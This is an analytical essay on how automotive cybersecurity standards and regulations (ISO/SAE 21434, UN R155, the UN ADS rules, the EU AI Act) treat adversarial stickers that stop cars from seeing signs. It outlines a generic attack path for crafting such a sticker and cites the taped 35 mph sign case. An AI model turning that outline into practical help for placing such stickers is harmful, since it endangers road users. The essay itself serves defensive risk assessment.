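Suppose a level 4 car has to stop at stop signs, and someone puts a crafted sticker on one. ISO/SAE 21434 applies to an "item", which is a component or set of components that implements a vehicle function. Here the item is the camera, the computer that runs the perception model, the planner and the brake control. The sign is outside the item, in what ISO/SAE call the operational environment.

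An asset is an object that "has value, or contributes to value", and it has properties worth protecting. The sign has value, but the carmaker doesn't own it and can't guard it. The camera data belong to the item, but they show the altered sign accurately. The best candidate for the asset is the list of detected objects that the perception model passes to the planner. This list should contain a stop sign and doesn't, so it has lost its integrity.

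The team could call the property correctness instead of integrity, because ISO/SAE 21434 defines a cybersecurity property as an "attribute that can be worth protecting". A strict security engineer might object to "integrity" because it means protection from unauthorised changes, and here the model produced the wrong list and nobody changed it.

Published analyses differ on which asset is attacked. Pavlitska and colleagues treat a crafted object in the scene as an attack on the integrity of sensor data, but a sticker on a vehicle as an attack on the perception outputs. *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, by Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues, defines a "roadside" attacker who alters the car's surroundings, for instance by painting signs. Its table lists this attacker as a threat to the sensor data and the perception function but not to the software.

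The damage scenario is that the car enters the junction without stopping and another vehicle hits it. The threat scenario is that the list of detected objects loses its integrity, so the planner receives no stop sign. Breier and Hou recommend leaving the attack technique out of the threat scenario and describing it in the attack path. For the sticker, the path might be:

1. Obtain the car's perception model, or a similar one.
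2. Search for a pattern that hides stop signs from it.
3. Print the pattern and test it on a real sign.
4. Put it on the target sign and leave.

A forged message inside the car could realise the same threat scenario by another path. For a scenario with several paths, the standard gives the example of using the highest feasibility rating among them. If the team does this and rates the forged message as more feasible than the sticker, the sticker does not affect the final risk value, and the team may choose a treatment that only protects messages.

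### Whether the definitions admit the sticker

These definitions don't require the attacker to touch the vehicle. An attacker is any person, group or organisation that carries out an attack path, and an attack path is a set of deliberate actions. The first example ISO/SAE give of a weakness is a "missing requirement or specification". A carmaker that never wrote a requirement about tape has a weakness in this sense, and it becomes a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it.

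The word "deliberate" is awkward because it makes the choice of responsible team depend on intent. If a fan puts a band's sticker on a stop sign and it happens to keep the model from detecting the sign, there is no attack, and the safety team handles the case under ISO 21448. If someone places an identical sticker to cause a crash, the security team handles it. The car's cameras record the same thing in both cases, so an engineer who looks at the recording can't at first tell which case it is.

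### Three ways to rate feasibility

The ratings in this example are illustrative. A side collision at a junction can kill, so the safety impact is severe. The financial impact might be moderate, the operational impact major and the privacy impact negligible. Marques and colleagues say the criteria for rating impact come from ISO 26262, and Part 3 of that standard is the only normative reference in ISO/SAE 21434. The security team should therefore be able to take the hazard's severity from the safety team's analysis.

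Feasibility is much harder to rate. An annex to the standard gives three example approaches, the simplest of which is based only on the attacker's route to the target. Network attacks get a high rating, attacks from an adjacent network a medium rating, local attacks a low rating and physical attacks a very low rating.

The categories describe ways into a vehicle's electronics, and none of them really fits a road sign. An analyst might choose "physical" because a sticker is a physical object, which gives a risk of 2, but the attacker has no physical access to the car. An analyst could reasonably choose "adjacent" because the sticker acts on the car from nearby, which would give a risk of 4. Marques and colleagues describe the approach as rating an attack more feasible the more remote the attacker can be. The person who placed the sticker can be in another city when the car arrives, which suggests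 an even higher rating.

The second approach borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general method for rating software flaws:

$$E=8.22\times V\times C\times P\times U$$

*V* is the attack route, *C* the complexity of the attack, *P* the privileges the attacker needs and *U* whether a user has to do something. For a physical route, *V* is 0.20, and Breier and Hou calculate that the other three factors multiply to at most 0.556, so *E* can't exceed 0.91. The standard rates anything up to 1.05 as very low, so an attack the analyst classes as "physical" gets that rating whatever the sticker or the model.

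The third approach adds up points for what the attacker needs. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low and 25 or more very low. The table applies it to three illustrative attackers.

| Factor | New sticker, five weeks' work | New sticker, four weeks' work | Copy of a published sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 |
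| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the item | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 31 | 18 | 1 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium | High |
| Risk, with severe impact | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The first two attackers differ only by a week of work, but that week takes the attack past one month and adds 13 points. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) recommends penetration testing for risks above 3, so a team following that advice would test the four-week sticker and skip the five-week one. Nobody can estimate the time needed to fool a neural network to within a week.

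### What happens when someone publishes the attack

The last column shows the effect of publication. Breier and Hou found the same pattern in hardware attacks. In one example, using an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a car's check of its software scores 27 points for the first attacker and 11 for someone who repeats the attack with the same equipment. The feasibility rating rises from very low to high even though the component is unchanged.

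Publishing a sticker attack doesn't always have such a strong effect. The last column assumes that the published sticker works on this particular car, but in tests on four commercial cars, stickers prepared on other models rarely worked. A paper about a public detector would probably shorten the expert's work from five weeks to four or fewer, which is enough to raise the risk from 2 to 4. The drop to a single point would come if someone published a pattern that worked on the car itself.

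Breier and Hou propose rating a known attack from the start as if the attacker were copying it, unless evidence shows that an attacker must repeat the work for each unit. They note that vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives others plenty of time to copy a method. Their rule is for hardware, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a perception model, since every car of a given type may run the same one.

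Another option would be to report two ratings, one for the effort of finding an attack and one for the effort of repeating it. Evaluators of smart cards already do this, but ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make the distinction. For the five-week sticker, the two totals would be 31 and 1, which is much more informative than either number alone. Schröder and Breier (2024) similarly concluded that no single value can represent the attacker's effort. *RMF*, their framework for measuring risks to machine-learned models in autonomous vehicles, reports four values that the reader has to interpret individually.

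### Treating the risk

The team may decide to retain a risk of 2. If it does so because of an assumption, for example that making a working sticker takes an expert more than a month, it records that reason as a cybersecurity claim. The team should monitor whether the claim still holds, because it may become false as soon as someone publishes instructions for making the sticker.

With a risk of 4 or 5, the team would probably want to reduce it by adding a map of stop signs, slowing the car at every junction or making the model more resistant to altered signs. It could avoid much of the risk by allowing the feature only on mapped roads. Sharing the risk with the road authority is less promising. The authority could inspect its signs, and ISO/SAE 21434 allows a cybersecurity concept to include requirements on the operational environment, but a carmaker can't make a public authority follow them.

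An engineer might argue that none of this is worthwhile because anyone can unscrew the sign and take it away. In Breier and Hou's more precise version of this argument, one attack path "dominates" another if it can cause at least the same damage and requires no more time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity or equipment. Stealing a stop sign arguably dominates putting a sticker on it. If nothing in the car could counter the theft, the team could record that fact and stop worrying about the sticker.

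But a map can counter the theft, in which case Breier and Hou would have the team deal with the theft first and then reassess the sticker. The argument also fails for attacks that make the car see something false, because removing the sign would not have the same effect. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a report from two EU bodies, describes a 35 mph sign that a Tesla read as 85 after researchers lengthened part of the 3 with black tape.

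### A weakness without a simple patch

ISO/SAE 21434 requires carmakers to manage vulnerabilities until cybersecurity support ends. To fix a flaw in the Bluetooth software, an engineer usually corrects the code, checks that the attack no longer works and sends out an update.

A sticker exploits errors that are spread across a trained model, not caused by a single line of code. The carmaker can retrain the model with pictures of the sticker, and the new model may well recognise that sign. But it will have errors of its own, and the attacker can search for a new sticker that exploits them. Dede and colleagues say that training on attacked images protects against only a limited set of attacks and affects accuracy and training time.

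This also makes it hard to decide when the problem is fixed. The team can test in an afternoon whether this particular sticker still fools the model, but no number of tests can prove that the model resists every sticker covering a tenth of the sign. The team has to choose which of these to require, and if it requires only the first, it could close the case while the car remains vulnerable to other stickers.

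The EU report underrates this difficulty. It gives the altered sign a low "cascade effect" because only cars that pass the sign are affected, and a medium recovery effort because someone can restore the sign within hours. Both ratings are right for one sign, but not for a published pattern that works on thousands of signs and every car with the same model. For hardware, Breier and Hou ask whether an attack's result extends beyond one unit, for instance because all units share a key. The same question applies to cars that share a perception model.

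### The case for leaving signs to the security team

Some engineers already treat stickers on road signs as an ordinary cybersecurity problem. Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025), in *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"*, list them among the security risks of AI and link traffic sign recognition to this kind of attack. They say attackers no longer need direct access to a vehicle to influence it. Wooderson and Ward lead cybersecurity and functional safety work at HORIBA MIRA, so this view isn't limited to one of those fields.

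There are several good reasons to handle an altered road sign in the cybersecurity process. A TARA can cover sensors as well as networks, and safety is one of its four impact categories, so a possible death at a junction gets the top impact rating. Security engineers are used to asking what an opponent would try next. They also monitor new attacks and respond to incidents, and UN Regulation 155 already requires a vehicle-level cybersecurity risk assessment for type approval. If every safety team developed its own knowledge of attackers, the carmaker would pay for the same work several times and probably get a worse result.

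Putting the expertise in one place is sensible, but the argument for it depends on who is in the security team. Dede and colleagues call the lack of security knowledge among AI developers and designers a major barrier, and they recommend teams that combine experts in vehicles, machine learning and cybersecurity. A group that knows wireless links and cryptographic keys may be no better than a group of brake engineers at finding a sticker that fools a neural network. The carmaker therefore has to make sure that the team includes people with that skill.

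### Ratings in published analyses

Few published analyses rate attacks on perception, and they don't use the same scales.

| Analysis | Attack | Impact | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dede and colleagues | Altered sign or lane marking | Medium to high | Not rated | Not rated |
| Cassou-Mounat and colleagues | Altered surroundings | Expert judgement | Expert judgement | No numerical value |
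| Pavlitska and colleagues | Sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road | High | Medium | High |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | Unfamiliar object that makes the model fail | High | Medium | High |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | Rapid scene changes that slow perception | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Dede and colleagues rate the alteration as anywhere from easy to hard for people to notice. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues, who worked in a French research project from 2021 to 2024, sort threats by whether they need dedicated technical tests, a conventional audit or neither. They considered impact, feasibility and difficulty of testing, but call the sorting "rather empirical" and give no formulas.

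Pavlitska and colleagues come closest to a complete TARA for a crafted input. They rate the sticker's feasibility as medium because the attacker needs to get physically close. This rating matches the "adjacent" reading of the stop-sign example and is two levels above "very low", the standard's example rating for a physical route. They use three levels where the standard has four, so their result can't be converted exactly. The example matrix gives a risk of 4 if their "high" impact means severe and 3 if it means major.

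Their joint analysis also shows why safety and security need separate ratings. If a model accepts physically impossible objects, such as a floating pedestrian, they judge the safety impact to be fairly low but the security risk to be higher, because an attacker can create such objects on purpose. A team that carried over only the safety rating would give this weakness too little attention.

Pavlitska and colleagues also mention a 2023 study by Ghosh and others that applied a TARA to vehicle perception and included attacks on traffic signs as one scenario. Ghosh continued this work in a doctoral dissertation, *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2024). In *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?* (2024), Chakraborty and Chen calculated and ranked risk scores for physical attacks on perception. They describe their assessment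 as the first quantitative one of its kind.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) proposes a threat model that sorts attacks by whether they target the data, the model or its input. The sticker targets the input, but the weakness it exploits comes from the model and its training data, so a team would need to consider all three.

### ISO/SAE PAS 8475

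The ISO and SAE working group is preparing a supplement, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, on two concepts that could affect how thoroughly a carmaker deals with the sticker. A cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) sets how rigorous the engineering work must be. Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) specifies how hard an attack should be once protections are in place.

An annex of the 2021 standard already includes the CAL, with four levels. The annex's example derives the level from the impact and the attacker's route, so it has the same problem with the word "physical". If the route is physical, an attack with severe impact gets CAL2, the lowest level the example allows for that impact. The 2025 draft reduces the levels to three: basic, intermediate and advanced, according to GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025).

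Wooderson (2025), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, describes a proposed scheme in which the cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) determines how independent the assessment must be. CAL1 requires no cybersecurity assessment. CAL2 requires an assessor who doesn't report to the same direct superior as the team, and CAL3 requires one who is independent of the whole department. Labelling the sticker "physical" rather than "adjacent" could therefore affect whether an outsider examines the stop-sign analysis. The requirements of ISO/SAE 21434 itself still apply at every level.

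TAF may be more useful for altered signs because it lets a carmaker tell a supplier how much resistance it expects. If the carmaker asks for a feasibility of "low" or below, an attack must score at least 20 points on the example scale, but a published sticker that works on the car scores only one. After publication, keeping the model's details secret can't raise the score enough. The supplier would need a measure that still works against a known sticker, such as a check against a map. But GlobalPlatform reports that TAF appears only in an informative annex of the draft, so a carmaker could conform without using it.

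Publication has taken longer than planned. The project began in November 2022, and in December 2025 Wooderson's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) still gave the first quarter of 2026 as the expected date. DIN lists a draft dated July 2026, and in October Breier and Hou described the document as under publication. The final text may differ from the details reported in 2025. The 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is also under review, so the working group could add a worked example in which the attack comes through the camera.

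### What the safety team needs back

ISO/SAE 21434 does require the two teams to communicate. Under requirement RQ-05-05, the organisation must identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity, maintain communication channels between them and coordinate the exchange of relevant information. A note lists functional safety as one of these disciplines. The examples of information to exchange are threat scenarios and hazards, the two teams' goals, and conflicting requirements. They don't include test results or retained risks, so a carmaker could arguably comply without sharing the information a safety case needs.

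The risk value alone is of little use to the safety team. A value of 2 for the stop sign means that the harm would be severe and the attack seemed difficult when somebody rated it. It gives no information about what the car does when it meets the sticker, which is what a safety claim about junctions depends on. To rest a claim on the security team's work, the safety team needs at least:

- The limits of the attack that the team considered, such as the size of the sticker and whether the attacker has a copy of the model.
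- The behaviour of the whole car in the worst attack found, and which measure prevented a crash if there wasn't one.
- Any risk that the security team has retained, with the reason, so that the safety team can check it against its own claims.
- The versions of the model, software and map that were tested, and the events that would reopen the decision.

Breier and Hou's rules for hardware are a good model for the evidence. Under these rules, a component gets no credit for resisting an attack until the required evidence exists. A description of the protective design doesn't count, because it shows that protection exists but not how strong it is. Breier and Hou would reopen a decision after a change to the architecture or the expected attackers, or when someone publishes a relevant attack. Retraining a perception model should also reopen the decision, since it can change which stickers work.

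If a supplier trained the model, the carmaker may not have the access it needs to search for the sticker that disrupts sign recognition most. ISO/SAE 21434 provides for a cybersecurity interface agreement that divides the work between customer and supplier. Before signing the contract, the carmaker should use this agreement to request the attack search and its results, because the supplier has little reason to disclose poor results later.

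A made-up result shows how the safety team could use such a report. Suppose the car stops in all 200 trials with altered signs that are on its map, but drives into the junction in 60 of 100 trials with signs that are not. The map is missing one stop sign in 500. If the attacker picks signs at random, the chance that the car fails to stop at an altered sign is about

$$\frac{1}{500}\times 0.6=0.0012$$

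This is the probability *p* in the crash-rate criterion for ISO/TS 5083, which the earlier example assumed to be 0.5. The new figure is much lower, but an attacker who can find out which signs are missing from the map will choose one of those, and the probability is then 0.6. The safety team could use the lower figure only if the security team had also examined whether an attacker can find the gaps in the map. Otherwise the safety team would have to close the gaps or keep the car away from roads where the map is incomplete.

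## Crafted inputs in UN vehicle regulations and the EU AI Act

The three frameworks may leave out a duty to address crafted inputs, and binding rules impose only part of that duty. UN Regulation 155 makes carmakers assess every relevant cybersecurity risk, but its list of threats doesn't include altered road signs. The EU AI Act has an article that explicitly covers crafted inputs, but that article doesn't apply directly to cars. A new UN regulation on automated driving requires a safety case, but it is not yet in force as of December 2026.

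### Cybersecurity approval under UN Regulation 155

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the UN's work on vehicle rules. Type approval is the official confirmation that a type of vehicle meets the rules, and countries that apply UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) refuse it to carmakers that don't manage cybersecurity properly. A carmaker first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes for finding, treating and monitoring risks. An approval authority then checks the risk assessment for each vehicle type and tests a sample of the protections.

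The risk assessment must be "exhaustive", covering every threat in Part A of Annex 5 and "any other relevant risk". The carmaker must then protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies and test the protections before approval.

Whether Regulation 155 covers a stop sign altered with tape depends partly on its definition of cybersecurity, which is protecting vehicles and their functions from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". ISO/TS 5083 adds a note about malicious changes to the driving environment. Regulation 155 has no such note, so a carmaker could argue that tape on a metal sign isn't a cyber threat.

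The other definitions are wider. A threat is a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. A vulnerability is an exploitable weakness, much as in ISO/SAE 21434, so a perception model that overlooks taped signs could count as having one. The computer that runs the model is also an electronic component. The regulation doesn't define "cyber" separately, so neither reading is clearly wrong.

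### The nearest entries in Annex 5

Part A groups its threats under seven headings, including back-end servers, communication channels and software updates. Four of its examples most closely resemble a taped sign.

| Entry | Threat | Fit with a taped stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Fake messages, for instance from other vehicles or navigation satellites | Poor, because a metal sign sends no message |
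| 6.1 | Accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source | Good in everyday language, but the entry concerns communication channels |
| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Partial, because a camera is a sensor but the entry concerns the vehicle's connectivity |
| 32.1 | Manipulating the information that a sensor collects | Closest, but the entry concerns physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems |

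Entry 32.1 gives the example of someone using a magnet to tamper with a sensor connected to the gearbox. The sensor can be undamaged and accurately report a magnetic field that someone has falsified. Similarly, a camera can accurately photograph a sign that someone has altered with tape. But the magnet attack requires physical access to the car, and the listed mitigation, preventing and detecting unauthorised access, does not address a taped sign at a junction.

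A more useful mitigation appears beside entry 20.3, which concerns attempts to get around monitoring systems. It is to compare data from different sources, which could reduce attacks on sensors. For example, a car could check its camera data against a map. The annex includes both attacks on sensors and a defence that could work against a taped sign, but it doesn't apply either to a car's perception of the road.

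The UN has amended the list without closing this gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), an entry in an online catalogue of vehicle regulations, an amendment adopted in June 2023 was meant to improve the explanations and examples of spoofing. The spoofing examples in the current text still involve messages. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed further changes to Annex 5 to cover companies that operate automated vehicles, since an attacker who breaks into an operator's computers could send commands to its cars. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal again lists false messages, injected code and malware as the threats.

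### When a carmaker leaves out the sign

The regulation expressly requires authorities to refuse approval if the carmaker has not considered the risks from all the listed threats. If the carmaker leaves out an unlisted threat, such as a taped sign, the authority has to argue that it was a "relevant risk" and that the assessment was therefore not exhaustive. After years of published attacks on sign recognition, this argument seems strong for a car that drives itself, but it is weaker for a car that only displays the speed limit.

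If the carmaker includes the sign but rates it low, the authority may not test it, because authorities concentrate their tests on risks that the carmaker has rated high. The rating can depend on whether an analyst calls a sticker a "physical" attack, as the stop-sign example for ISO/SAE 21434 showed.

Authorities could settle the question without amending the regulation. Each one has to tell the others which methods and criteria it uses, and they can object. If they can't agree, the responsible UN working party sets an interpretation that all of them must follow. An authority that required attack tests for perception models could therefore start a process that leads to a rule that binds all of them.

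The authorities' staff should be able to understand the problem, because Regulation 155 requires them to have cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment. A footnote lists ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and the predecessor of ISO 21448 as examples, but not ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083 or AMLAS.

Regulation 155 also applies after approval. The carmaker must keep monitoring for new attacks, respond within a reasonable time and report to the approval authority at least once a year. A carmaker that treats stickers as a cybersecurity matter has to reassess the risk if someone publishes a sticker attack that works on its cars.

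By the test used for the frameworks, Regulation 155 requires an assessment of crafted inputs only if they count as a relevant cybersecurity risk. It doesn't require an argument that the vehicle is safe when it encounters such an input. A carmaker whose safety team refers the taped sign to its cybersecurity team therefore can't assume that the law requires the cybersecurity team to address it.

### The status of the UN rules on automated driving

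The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts with the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that grant type approval and recognise each other's approvals, while countries have to write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law.

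Despite the vote, Regulation No. 185 is still legally a draft. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the member countries on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

The global regulation doesn't bind carmakers by itself either. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of the regulation, but can notify the UN if it decides not to. Meanwhile, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. The comment period runs until July 2027.

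### The safety case and the careful driver

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case much like the one in ISO/TS 5083. Regulation No. 185 will make this safety case a condition of approval.

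The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. This supports covering a stop sign altered with tape in the safety case, because a careful driver would recognise the sign and stop. A system that drives on performs worse than the benchmark, regardless of who applied the tape or which team was responsible.

A carmaker could reply that the comparison with a careful driver concerns overall safety. GlobalAutoRegs gives this reply some support by calling the careful driver a "general concept" in a summary of draft guidance on the rules. It is therefore unclear whether the benchmark applies to average or worst-case performance.

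### Cybersecurity in the new UN rules

The drafters did discuss cybersecurity. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA informal group status report to GRVA*, the UN group on vehicle cybersecurity presented its thoughts on requirements for automated driving in January 2026 and reviewed the cybersecurity requirements in the global regulation again in April. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes cybersecurity under the new rules as a duty throughout the vehicle's life, consistent with Regulation 155.

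If that is right, the new rules largely leave attacks to Regulation 155, whose list of threats doesn't mention altered signs. But these descriptions are too brief to show what the new regulation requires when someone interferes with a car's perception. None of the six headings in NHTSA's summary of the draft is on cybersecurity, though the text under any of them could still mention attacks. The UN publishes the draft regulation online for free, unlike the ISO documents, so a carmaker can check the wording there.

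Under an earlier version of the draft reporting guidance, carmakers were to report when an attacker had compromised a safety-relevant control unit, one of the car's computers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to replace this with any cybersecurity threat to such a unit. The new wording would fit a taped sign better, because taping a sign doesn't compromise a control unit, but it still focuses on the computer rather than the road. Reports would have to align with Regulation 155 where it applies. The World Forum is due to adopt the guidance in March 2027.

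None of the summaries of these UN documents mentions ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083 or AMLAS. Even a Dutch proposal of October 2026 for an AI management system refers to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and a general standard on managing AI, but not to ISO/PAS 8800. Under this proposal, authorities would examine how a company develops and monitors its AI, but would not require AI-specific tests for each product or a new approval for each model update. A carmaker could then retrain its model quickly after someone published a sticker that fools it, but authorities might not check whether a new sticker fools the retrained model.

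A second phase, due to produce proposals by January 2029, will consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the entire driving task. Japan points out that such systems depend less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy. This reduced reliance on maps also removes one of the best protections against an altered sign. The United Kingdom wants the same phase to resolve cases where the current text sets a requirement but provides no way to assess it.

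### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act deals with crafted inputs more directly than either UN regulation. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Its robustness provisions cover errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Its cybersecurity provisions require systems to resist outsiders who try to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. They also require developers to take suitable measures against listed attacks, including training-data tampering and inputs designed to make a model err.

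A taped stop sign fits this description well, because the tape changes the model's output. The article also makes intent less of a problem than it is under ISO/SAE 21434. The robustness rule covers a sticker that hides a sign by accident, and the cybersecurity rule covers one that an attacker places. The same company has to comply with both rules, so it gains little by arguing about which one applies.

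Article 15 requires measures against crafted inputs only where appropriate, and doesn't specify how resistant a system must be. It also doesn't require a safety argument about what the whole vehicle does when the model errs. In terms of the three treatments, it places crafted inputs under cybersecurity and requires protective measures.

### How far the Act reaches vehicles

Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to AI in cars that need type approval. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the EU's two main vehicle regulations, 2018/858 on type approval and 2019/2144 on general safety, in a separate section of the Act's first annex. For products in that section, the Act's high-risk requirements apply to carmakers only through the laws that govern those products.

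To make that possible, the Act amended both vehicle regulations. When the European Commission adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components in vehicles, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including Article 15. A model that finds stop signs for a driverless car would almost certainly count as a safety component. But this duty falls on the Commission, not the carmaker, and the Commission can take a requirement into account without copying it. Until the Commission adopts a rule, a carmaker that ignores crafted inputs doesn't breach Article 15.

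The duty could also matter when the EU adds UN Regulation No. 185 to its list of type-approval requirements, because the Commission updates that list under one of the amended provisions. The Commission couldn't rewrite the UN text, but it could supplement it.

### A security rule for automated parking

The Commission has already used the other provision for automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amends the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles and lifts the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type for cars that park themselves. Its recitals don't mention the AI Act. That isn't surprising, because the Commission adopted the regulation in March 2026, and under the original Act the duty to take Article 15 into account was to start in August 2026.

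Even so, one binding sentence in the regulation may cover some crafted inputs. If the parking system relies on information from outside the vehicle, the "availability, compatibility and security" of that information must be ensured while the system is running. One example the regulation gives of external infrastructure is markers that help the car locate itself. If someone altered such a marker so that the car misjudged its own position, the information would no longer be secure.

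This reading isn't certain, because the word "compatibility" suggests that the Commission was thinking mainly of data from the car park's computers. If it is right, the carmaker can't leave the problem to the car park's owner, because the regulation makes the carmaker solely responsible for compliance. An approval authority can also demand extra test scenarios within the operational design domain. The rule on foreseeable misuse, however, covers only people inside the vehicle. All the parking rules apply only up to 30 km/h, so they give no protection at an ordinary junction.

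### What the Digital Omnibus changed

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, now gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The delay makes little difference to carmakers because Article 15 didn't apply to them directly before the change.

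According to its title, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act and the aviation and machinery regulations, but neither of the two vehicle regulations. The Commission's duty to take Article 15 into account for cars therefore appears unchanged.

The Omnibus brought the treatment of machinery closer to that of cars. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the example of a forklift truck whose AI should brake for people but fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind boxes. The original Act would have applied Article 15 directly to such a braking system if it counted as high-risk. Now the safeguards have to come through the machinery rules.

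Ståhl and Romani write that manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, but object that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. The same objection applies to a carmaker that relies on ISO/PAS 8800 or ISO/TS 5083. They also warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. A narrower definition would also mean that the Commission has to consider Article 15 in fewer vehicle rules.

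For machinery, the Commission has until August 2028 to transfer the AI safeguards. The 2024 Act set no such deadline for cars.
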